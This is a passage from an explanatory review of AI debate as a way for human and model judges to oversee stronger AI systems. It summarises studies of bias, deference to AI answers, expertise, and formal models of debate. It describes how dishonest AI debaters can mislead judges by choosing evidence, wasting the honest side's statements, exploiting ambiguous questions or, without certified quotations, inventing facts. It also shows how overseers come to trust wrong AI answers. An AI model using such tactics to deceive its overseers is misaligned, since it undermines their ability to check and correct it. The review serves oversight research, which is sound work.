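Knowledge from training is enough to explain the small changes in most commercial models without an induced belief, since a judge that already answers 90% of questions correctly has little left to learn from a debate. Debate helped model judges a great deal in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where the judges could not have known the answers because the story was hidden from them. Prior knowledge also affects the comparison between people and models. Claude Sonnet 4 without an induced belief lost accuracy in debate but still finished at 78.9%, well above the human judges' 57.6%, so someone who only wanted correct verdicts on questions like these would choose the model. The comparison is a poor guide to questions whose answers are not in anyone's training data, which are the questions debate is meant for. A closer test would train a false belief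 into a model, so that it was not following an instruction or suppressing better knowledge, but neither study did this.

Carro and colleagues' remaining explanation is the gap in ability between judge and debater. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to gain much from its arguments, and the small open models may be too weak to assess them. People, who presumably know far less than the debater about these topics, did benefit. The researchers call this interpretation tentative because they never varied the gap by itself and people differ from language models in much more than ability. The gap alone also cannot explain the results for their two OpenAI judges. Debate helped GPT-5.2 but not GPT-4o when no belief was induced. With a false belief, it helped GPT-4o and made GPT-5.2 worse, although the gap between each model and the debater had not changed.

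## How judges weigh evidence unevenly and defer to AI

Two judges can start with the same belief, read the same debate and reach different verdicts because they weighed the evidence differently. In the formula for a verdict, this weight is the exponent w. In motivated reasoning, a judge wants one answer to be true and weighs the evidence so as to reach it. Confirmation bias requires only an existing belief, and automation bias requires only trust in the machine. Someone hired to check an AI's work usually has no stake in the answer, so these two biases are more likely than motivated reasoning.

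### From selective attention to a fair-seeming verdict

A judge who leans towards one answer may skim the other side's case, or read it in full but more critically. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, report two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and then judged them weaker. A judge who spends a long time on the opposing case may therefore still be biased against it.

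Most arguments have some flaws, so a judge who looks for flaws on only one side will find them only there. Those flaws may all be real, so the judge can defend each step of the verdict and sincerely believe it was impartial. In an eye-tracking experiment by Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), reported in *Argumentative Experience*, one participant admitted to looking first for support for an existing view, but said they had "kept an open mind and made sure I wasn't biased toward it." That may have been true of this person, but the participants as a group chose to hear from fewer opponents than allies. Asking judges whether they were fair is therefore a poor way to check for bias.

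### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

The best-known demonstration that people weigh evidence unevenly is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers showed 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment two purported studies of whether it deters murder, one that seemed to confirm the student's view and one that seemed to contradict it. The students read a summary of each study, then a fuller account with criticisms, and rated its quality. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so a preference for one method could not explain the ratings.

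Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them, and its procedures, more convincing, and reported that their beliefs had shifted accordingly. Lord and colleagues called the uneven ratings biased assimilation and argued that it can lead to attitude polarisation, in which opposing camps move further apart after reading the same mixed evidence.

Uneven weighting could cause this. Suppose each study, properly weighed, should change a reader's odds by a factor of 4, in opposite directions. A supporter who thinks it 67% likely that the death penalty deters murder has odds of 2 to 1. The study that finds deterrence gets full weight and raises the odds to 8 to 1. The opposing study gets half weight, so it divides the odds by 2 instead of 4, leaving them at 4 to 1, or 80%. An opponent who starts at 33% and gives half weight to the study that finds deterrence ends at 20%. The gap between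 the two readers grows from 33 points to 60, although each moved in the right direction after every study.

Later work has supported the uneven ratings more than the polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation. They also found polarisation on capital punishment when people reported how their own attitudes had changed. Such reports may differ from the change found by asking people for their attitudes before and after. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper, distinguishes people who went from a moderate view to an extreme one from those who began neutral and formed an opinion. It concludes that genuine polarisation is "a real but infrequent outcome" of reading mixed evidence.

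The most useful test for debate is *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020). Guess and Coppock repeated the death penalty procedure with nearly 700 people, but randomly varied how many favourable and unfavourable studies each person read. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, each unfavourable study lowered conservatives' belief by about 0.50 points, and each favourable one raised liberals' belief by about 0.30. Neither group moved away from the evidence. These unwelcome studies had larger estimated effects than the welcome ones (0.11 for conservatives, not significant, and 0.18 for liberals), contrary to what biased assimilation would predict. However, ideology is only a rough guide to what someone thinks about deterrence, and people already near the end of a scale have little room to move further in that direction.

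Debate can still work when judges give unwelcome evidence half weight, because a strong enough case will persuade them. If w were negative, good evidence for the truth would push judges away from it, and a stronger honest case would push them further. Guess and Coppock's experiments, which also covered gun control and the minimum wage, suggest that such judges are rare. The only hint of a backlash was among people who cared little about gun control, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

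Evidence changed people's factual beliefs more than their attitudes to policy. Studies that found a deterrent effect made liberals more likely to think that executions deter murder but did not detectably increase their support for executions. A debate over a factual claim may therefore work better on a partisan judge than a debate over the policy that depends on it.

### Agreement and argument quality

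People's view of a conclusion may also affect how they rate the argument for it. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026) asked people how far they believed eight claims, then had them rate arguments like those that circulate on social media. People's prior beliefs influenced the ratings more than the actual quality of the arguments did. If judges in a debate behave like this, a poor argument can beat a good one because the judges prefer its conclusion.

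FORRT, an organisation that tracks replications, lists one successful replication of the finding, though Deans-Browne led that study too. In *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) asked 840 British adults to rate identical arguments about immigration and asylum policy. People favourable to immigrants rated the pro-immigrant arguments as stronger, and people opposed to immigrants did the reverse.

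A judge who overrates every argument for their own side may still be able to tell a good argument from a bad one on the same side. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2023) measured this ability separately in an earlier analysis, *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, and found that it increased with the strength of people's beliefs. They had not expected this, and the effect did not appear when the same data were analysed another way. If the finding is right, committed judges might be good at choosing between two arguments for their own side. In a debate, however, they must compare an argument for their side with one against it, where a general preference for conclusions they agree with does the most damage.

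Language models can also let their prior beliefs affect how they rate an argument. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models rated a bare assertion 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness if training had disposed them to believe it, but rated a well-made opposing argument 1 or 2, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. The researchers trace much of the effect to direct preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

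### When distrust is reasonable

None of these ratings prove that a human judge is reasoning badly, since background knowledge can justify some distrust of a surprising study. A simple model shows how much disagreement this can explain. Suppose a study is reliable with probability r, in which case it reports the truth. Otherwise its result is a coin flip. If it reports that a claim is false, the likelihood ratio in favour of "false" is

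(1 + r) / (1 − r)

When r is one half, the ratio is 3. The table shows the results for two judges who both follow Bayes' theorem and start with the same level of trust in the study.

| Judge | Belief in the claim, before → after | Trust in the study, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% → 75% | 50% → 17% |
| Sceptic | 10% → 4% | 50% → 64% |

The believer now thinks the study is probably worthless, and the sceptic thinks it is probably sound. An experimenter who asked only about the study's quality would see biased assimilation, but neither judge has made a mistake. Both moved towards "false" and changed their odds by the same factor of 3.

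How far beliefs move is therefore the better test of bias. On this model, welcome and unwelcome studies of equal reliability should change the odds equally, and one of each should cancel out and leave both judges where they began. Motivated reasoning predicts a smaller shift for the unwelcome study. The test is imperfect because a judge might have good reason to think that researchers on one side are more careless or dishonest, which would justify unequal weights.

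An experimenter can separate reasonable distrust from motivated distrust by removing doubt about the source. If a tool certifies that a quotation is genuine, the judge no longer has reason to suspect the debater of inventing it, so only reasonable distrust should shrink. Several debate experiments already use certified quotations, but to help the judge rather than to test for this difference.

Another way to separate bias from rational distrust of surprising evidence is to give people a reason to want a conclusion without giving them any evidence for it. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) reviews research on lawyers that comes close to this test. It suggests that taking one side of a case pulls lawyers' own interpretation of the evidence towards that side. Being hired by the defendant is little evidence that the defendant is innocent, so rational distrust is a poor explanation. The finding concerns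 advocates, but a judge who hoped for a particular verdict might be biased in the same way. For the model judges that Zahraei and colleagues studied, doubting an argument's truth does not justify giving it a low score for rhetoric.

### Deferring to an AI that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues built their experiments around the situation that random assignment leaves out, in which people know that the AI is usually right.

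For Study 1, the researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific and asked each of them four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and gave their probabilities again. The instructions warned that the assistant was right most of the time but not always. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read two arguments by the model before their conversation, one for each answer, which made the procedure resemble a one-round debate.

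Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time, since the model alone scored 75%. Only those who had not read the two arguments scored significantly below the model (69%, compared with 73% for those who had). The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly.

The average hides how much worse participants did on the cases that are hard for a supervisor, those where the model is wrong. They correctly answered 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Even when the model was wrong, they more than doubled the odds they gave its answer, on average.

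Reading arguments for both answers reduced this deference. Participants who had read them multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for the others. They were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001), with no matching loss on those it got right. This is the study's best evidence for debate, but it comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. They found no sign that the arguments reduced deference more when the model was wrong than when it was right, so the arguments may have made people generally more cautious without making them better at spotting errors.

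The people who read both arguments also gave final probabilities with a worse average Brier score, which is surprising because they were no less accurate. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the other group confidently deferring to a model that was usually correct, and warn that the result may not hold under other conditions.

The 72 successes are weaker evidence than they seem that people can catch an AI's mistakes. In 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one earlier. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from what they learned, or did both. Most of the other 12 involved apparent slips or no useful information. Catching a model in a contradiction is a sensible tactic with GPT-3.5, but it would fail against a model that was consistently mistaken or lied competently.

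### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

Study 1 participants could not look anything up, and they spent a median of seven minutes on each question. Study 2 gave people much more opportunity to find mistakes. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered the same four subjects, but the Lojban ones were now about translation instead of grammar. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, gave a second probability, and then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a third. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

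The lists did not help. Freelancers who had them scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. Among the first 67 participants, the lists seemed to do slight harm. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

More worryingly, after researching online, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This held in the study's second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer on most of the questions, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they confirmed any of the claims in its answer. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. In a Lojban translation, for instance, an AI can define nine words correctly and the tenth incorrectly, and someone who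 looks up three of the nine will be reassured.

The freelancers weighed what they found incorrectly, but this may not be confirmation bias. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will sometimes come across misleading evidence and become surer of a false answer. Averaged over many questions, though, they should move towards the truth, so the average log odds of GPT-4's wrong answers should have fallen. The freelancers might have favoured evidence that supported the AI, or misjudged how misleading web pages are on questions difficult enough to fool GPT-4. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would need a large group to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

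Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did not see GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Someone who always deferred to GPT-4 would score 75%, and most people who saw its answers scored close to that. Seeing the answers may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones, although ten people are too few to be sure.

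Hiding the AI's answer from judges may not stop them from deferring to it. Recchia and colleagues point out that judges may be able to guess the answer, particularly if the question is whether the AI itself is trustworthy. Someone who has watched a system perform well for months will expect it to say that it is safe and will be inclined to believe it. An AI's arguments can also sway people on questions where they need little help. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026) reports that, on common-sense questions, AI-written arguments for an answer raised people's ratings of its plausibility and arguments against it lowered them.

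### Knowing when to defer

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone, on both a factual-knowledge test and a reading-comprehension test. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

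Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on the factual test, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages than people who answered incorrectly. The averages were 4.5 and 5.6 in the original data, and 3.6 and 5.8 in a replication. This fits a simple strategy in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says. One would not expect this pattern if long cross-examinations were exposing the model's errors.

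With that strategy, a person and a model can outscore either one alone without anyone evaluating an argument. If the person answers the 30% of questions they know for certain and defers to a model that is right on 70% of the rest, the pair will score 79%. Once a better model can correctly answer every question the person knows, the person adds nothing. The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, because difficult questions would also produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the reading test, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

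Deferring to a more knowledgeable adviser is reasonable, and it may be the best policy for someone who just wants an answer. But it is useless as a training signal, because a judge who approves every answer rewards false answers as much as true ones. In the version of their study published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues stress that their negative results apply only to the simple procedures they tested and are little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

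### Whether hearing two advocates helps

Lawyers have long argued about whether opposing advocates can counteract a judge's expectations. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested this in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972). They wrote 50 short factual statements about a tavern fight, half suggesting that the defendant had acted in lawful self-defence and half suggesting the opposite. College students served as judges, and the researchers led half of them to expect that the defendant was guilty. In the adversarial version, one student read aloud the prosecution's statements and another read the defence's. In the other version, a single person read all 50, still sorted into two groups.

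The number of presenters made no significant difference to judges who had not been led to expect a particular verdict. Judges who had been led to expect guilt convicted significantly more often when one person presented everything. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the statements that pointed to guilt. Judges seem to have resisted those statements better when they came from someone who was clearly the prosecutor.

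This is close to what debate needs, since both versions had the same content and differed only in whether there were visible opponents. The legal scholar Mirjan Damaska severely criticised the experiment in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975). His most important objection is that the case had no correct answer, so the students who followed their expectation may have been right to convict and the adversarial format may have led the others into error. He also noted that the judges had to take every statement as true, so they never assessed any evidence, and that the case was evenly balanced, which is when a small influence matters most. The version with one presenter did not resemble a real non-adversarial trial either, in which the judge questions the witnesses. Damaska thought the experiment showed only that in close cases, a two-sided summary of established facts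 counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a one-sided summary.

He proposed a better experiment, in which witnesses would watch a film of a staged crime and then testify before judges, whose findings could be checked against the film. Debate experiments with answer keys meet his main demand. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* describes one in which judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. His other worry still applies to such experiments, because both adversaries may have reasons to leave out a relevant fact, and they can make reliable testimony look doubtful.

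Presenting both sides of an issue has less effect when people can choose whom to listen to. Shi and colleagues had 40 students explore eight controversial topics, such as a universal basic income and whether to ban TikTok in schools, while an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. For half the topics, the students used a search engine that displays arguments for and against side by side. For the others, they read a round-table debate between characters played by GPT-4, whom they could add, remove or rewrite.

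The debates did not increase attention to opposing views compared with the search engine. Opposing arguments received 52% of reading time in the debates and 54% with the search engine, adjusted for the number of characters on each side. Beliefs changed by similar amounts. Shi and colleagues also report that debate "buffered" people who were especially prone to confirmation bias, but that effect was not statistically significant (p = .085 for reading time and .15 for the number of glances).

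The choice of characters is more revealing than the eye movements. On average, participants picked almost one fewer character who disagreed with them than who agreed. Some picked characters from only one side, and the researchers left those sessions out of the comparison of reading time, which must have made the debates look more balanced than they were. People who chose a larger share of opponents changed their minds more, though open-mindedness might explain both. In the standard form of AI debate, the judge cannot avoid the other side by excluding a debater, but can still skim that side's arguments.

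## What domain knowledge lets a judge check

A careful, impartial judge can still be unable to tell which debater is right. If one debater says that step 14 of a proof divides by zero and the other denies it, a judge who doesn't know enough mathematics to follow step 14 has no way to choose between them. It is harder to say how much a judge needs to know, because people use the word "expertise" for several different abilities.

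### Knowing the answer, checking a step and judging an argument

Suppose an AI has written a program to sort lists of numbers, and three judges have to decide whether it works. Ana has seen the program before and already knows that it crashes on an empty list. Ben doesn't know whether it works, but once a debater suggests trying an empty list, he can trace the code to check what happens. Carla cannot read code, but she is good at judging arguments and notices that the program's defender changes the subject whenever the empty list comes up.

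Ana does not need a debate, because it could only confirm her verdict or lead her to abandon it. Using her as a judge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people may have beaten an unreliable model by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

Debate is meant for judges like Ben. The value of his check depends on how reliable it is. If Ben initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the program is broken, he might trace the debater's example and conclude that the program crashes on it. If his checks are right with probability a, whether or not there is a bug, the likelihood ratio in favor of a bug is a / (1 − a).

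| How often Ben's checks are right | Likelihood ratio | His final probability that the program is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 50% |
| 95% | 19 | 83% |

In the top row, Ben has learned nothing, although the debater gave him a decisive counterexample.

Carla has to rely on style and trust. She can check whether a debater contradicted themselves, dodged a question or sounded evasive, and she can treat an unanswered objection as a sign that no answer exists. Michael and colleagues found that judges were less accurate with human consultants than with human debaters, even though the consultants quoted more of the story per round (402 characters against 362). They suggest that debate helped judges because a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes evidence for it. But an unanswered objection is only a useful clue if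 dishonest debaters run out of replies, and a fluent language model can always produce another one.

There is some evidence that people differ in Carla's skill. None of Michael and colleagues' judges had read the stories, but the two best were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and the better half of the judges were each right at least 90% of the time. Luck may explain part of this, since the study had 19 participants. If the two best judged 18 debates each, a judge of average accuracy (84%) would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record. With model judges, skill at judging is hard to separate from general ability. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest of their three model judges, was the most accurate with every debater, and Kenton and colleagues found that judging ability roughly followed the models' reported capabilities.

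### What judges gained from hidden texts

The first experiments on reading comprehension found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, most of them science fiction. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story. They were given only the story, the story with short extracts the writers had chosen to support each answer, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts made judges more accurate but the arguments did not, and accuracy was highest when judges had the extracts without the arguments. In a survey afterwards, judges who reported reading the extracts had done better than those who did not, while reported reading of the arguments made no significant difference.

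One possible reason was that the two arguments were written independently, so neither answered the other. The same group tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) by paying writers to rebut the original arguments in a second round. They kept the best 16 of 32 judges from a pilot, allowed five minutes for each judgment, and let judges abstain. The table gives the judges' answers after the second round.

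| Advice to judges | What they saw with the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain unless 60% sure | Extracts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain unless 60% sure | Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain unless 75% sure | Extracts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain unless 75% sure | Extracts, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

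The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either rule.

These judges could search the story themselves, so arguments could help them only by improving on direct reading. Michael and colleagues took away access to the story, and their judges did ten points better with debate than with consultancy. This is consistent with the earlier null results because Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments add anything to well-chosen extracts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge who depends on others for the extracts does better with two sources than with one.

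Such a judge depends heavily on the quality of the extracts. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate lost its advantage, with judges scoring 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants also misled judges less often than dishonest humans did. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 60% of the time when a human did.

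Khan and colleagues found a large advantage for debate with AI debaters when they had the model draft each argument 16 times and used the most persuasive draft. Even so, human judges most often went wrong because the honest debater made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan and colleagues' tests, quotations alone raised accuracy more than quotations and arguments together. Parrish and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their extracts.

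These results strengthen the case that much of the gain came from finding evidence and less from argument. The set-up also gave judges an unusually easy check, because anyone who can read can see that a certified sentence comes from the story and decide whether it supports the claim. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the certification, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Kenton and colleagues doubt that people will have such a tool when they oversee systems that know much more than they do.

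Judges still made some mistakes when checking was easy. Michael and colleagues classified the reasons for wrong verdicts in human debates (24 verdicts, judging by the percentages), often giving more than one reason for each. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the honest debater had made a clear argument but the judge had missed it, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%, probably because these judges had verified quotations to rely on. People with nothing to check would presumably rely more on style.

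### When the judge sees the same material

If debaters mainly help by fetching evidence, they should help less when the judge already has it. Kenton and colleagues' experiments, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro debated before four different model judges, fit this. Where an article was hidden, giving it to the judge worked better than a debate, even for the weakest judge. Where nothing was hidden, the results on text-only questions depended on the judge:

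- GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate than when it answered alone (p = .037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = .1).
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma was too weak to benefit much from the arguments, and that debate had little to offer Gemini 1.5 Pro because it was no weaker than the debaters. They consider the results for the two models in between the best guide to overseeing stronger systems.

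A judge without a quotation tool has to check the debaters' reasoning itself. The researchers read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had given the wrong verdict. Twelve were logic puzzles, in which the judge must follow a chain of statements from axioms to a conclusion. Eleven of these failures came from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's reasoning. The same model played debater and judge, so it often failed to confirm as judge a flaw it had found as debater.

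By default, the judges gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Asking them to reason first either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy, so the missing reasoning doesn't seem to explain the lapse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weaker judges, when asked to reason, follow their own poor reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate.

The other 12 transcripts came from a test of common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a convenient reading. One could not be settled without looking something up. Skill at logic would not have helped in these cases, although someone who knew the subject might have recognised the intended reading.

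### A perfect reasoner who hears too few facts

All these judges made mistakes in reasoning, but even a flawless reasoner could not judge every debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) shows this with a simple mathematical model. In its "feature debate", the world consists of a long list of facts, and the question concerns some function f of them. The debaters know every fact. Each statement truthfully reveals one, and the judge can hear only N statements from each side. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them by Bayes' theorem, and ends with the expected value of f given the revealed facts.

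If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the honest debater always wins, because they can reveal all of them without the opponent's cooperation. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the worst-case error is the largest possible. For some questions, the error averages half the full range.

A judge might have to decide whether a bridge is safe, which requires all ten of its parts to be sound. From general experience, the judge gives each part an 80% chance of being sound, so the chance that all ten are sound is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The bridge is safe, and each debater may make five statements. The honest debater shows that five parts are sound, while the dishonest one talks about the paint. The judge now gives the bridge a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of being safe and wrongly concludes that it is unsafe, even though each step in the judge's reasoning was correct.

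A shrewder judge would reach the right answer by asking why the opponent had talked about paint. Naming one faulty part would have won the debate, so the opponent's failure to name one suggests that there isn't one. Kovařík and Carey's judge can't draw this inference because it learns only from the facts revealed, not from the debaters' choices. Real judges can, as in the holiday example from the original debate proposal, if they trust that the opponent would have found any fault that existed.

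Reading the debaters' motives does not help with every question. Suppose a machine has 20 parts, each equally likely to be faulty or sound, and the judge must decide whether an odd number are faulty. If the debaters can make only ten statements between them, the judge's probability stays at 50% whatever they say, because any part that remains unknown could change the answer.

Debaters could settle this question if they were allowed to make broader claims. One could say that the first ten parts contain an odd number of faults and the last ten an even number. Repeated halving would then narrow the dispute to a single part, as in the prime-counting example. The judge would only need to inspect that part and understand how the halves combine. Ben has this kind of expertise, which is much less than knowing the answer. Kovařík and Carey leave such broad claims out of their model but think they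 are probably critical to debate's success.

The model also shows why a few strong arguments can mislead a judge when many weak ones point the other way. If the pieces of evidence are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the truth has 20 points in its favour, each worth 1.5 to 1, and the falsehood has three, each worth 4 to 1. Together, the evidence favours the truth by about 52 to 1. But if each debater can make only three statements, the judge hears evidence worth 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 to 1 for the truth and 4³ = 64 to 1 for the falsehood. Starting from even odds, the judge then gives the truth a 5% chance.

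A dishonest debater can also waste the honest one's time. Kovařík and Carey construct questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix. Once the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the honest debater must use a statement to explain the fix. In a harder version, answering one objection takes several statements. The honest debater does not have to supply facts the judge already knows, so relevant background knowledge acts like extra rounds of debate.

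### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In a study released in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, chooses whether to agree or disagree. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. The study compares this format with consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic. Unlike standard debate, neither format requires a model to defend an assigned answer.

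The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. A program can check the answers to both the problems and the puzzles.

The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for "correct" verdicts and one for "incorrect" verdicts. Each F1 score combines two proportions: how many of the judge's verdicts of that type were right, and how many of the answers that deserved that verdict received it. A judge who approves every answer from a proposer that is right 70% of the time has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

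The table shows the five pairings. The solve rates are the shares of problems each model solved alone, and the gain is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and consultancy. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates, debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
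| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

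In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong answers judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right answers they rejected barely changed. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It tended to reject correct answers when it saw no arguments, and the largest change in its verdicts with debate was that it accepted more correct answers.

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet it gained as much as a judge that could solve two-thirds of its programming problems. On the puzzles, a critic could point to a square where the proposer's rule gave the wrong result, and on the programming problems it could supply an input that made the program fail. Checking such an objection is much easier than finding the solution, so on these tasks a model could judge the answers even when it lacked the knowledge to solve most of the problems itself.

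Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help, the first being that the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured this by comparing the critic's macro-F1 with that of a judge that saw only the problem and the proposed answer. The critic had a clear lead in the three successful pairings. In the other two, it was slightly worse than gpt-oss-20B and only 0.7 points better than Qwen3-4B. A simpler test was whether the stronger model is better at checking answers than at producing them. That is of little use to a judge that checks just as well, and it did not predict which pairings would succeed because it was true of all five.

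The second condition is that the judge must verify what the critic says, for example by running the critic's counterexample through the program. A judge fails this condition if it only notes that the critic and proposer disagree and decides which sounds more credible. The two judges that did not benefit checked much less often once a critic had spoken. With only the opening statements, gpt-oss-20B's rate of checking was 67% without a critic and 16% with one.

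The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's, but a judge who simply copied the critic would have done about as well. From the transcripts, these judges seem to have done more than copy. Showing that checking matters, however, would require a pairing in which the critic was clearly better and the judge did not check. There was no such pairing, because both conditions failed in the same two pairings. Copying would also be dangerous in training, because a critic could then win by asserting whatever suited it.

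The small number of pairings is also a problem for the first condition. There were only five, two of them failures, so a measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the two failures last. The researchers considered at least three measures, and the chance that at least one of three such unrelated measures would fit this well is about 27%. Elasky and colleagues call their account a hypothesis. They also note that the three successful pairings used the most capable models, so a broader difference in ability could explain the split.

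The size of the benefit from debate depends partly on the judge's prompt. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-35B simpler judging instructions, it did better in consultancy, and the benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. They treat the lower figure as the more robust estimate. The gpt-oss pairing still showed no benefit with these instructions, and the puzzle pairings have not been tested with them.

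Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who also saw the rebuttals gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. In theory, longer debates are more powerful because each round narrows the dispute to something easier to check. On these tasks, the critic could apparently identify something checkable immediately. A second consultant did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems, so the judges needed an independent check more than additional argument.

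### Whether expertise protects against bias

So far, more knowledge has only seemed to help judges. An expert might still misuse their knowledge, or fall for the same tricks as anyone else. Court judges are an obvious group to study, since they know the law and weigh opposing arguments for a living.

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges in the United States for five common errors of judgment. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie illustrate it by asking whether the average law review article in 2012 had more or fewer than 11,432,839 words. People who have just considered that absurd figure are likely to give a higher estimate. Another was framing, in which people respond differently to the same outcome when it is described as a loss instead of a gain. All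 five errors affected the judges' decisions, although they seemed somewhat less prone than lay people to two of them, including framing.

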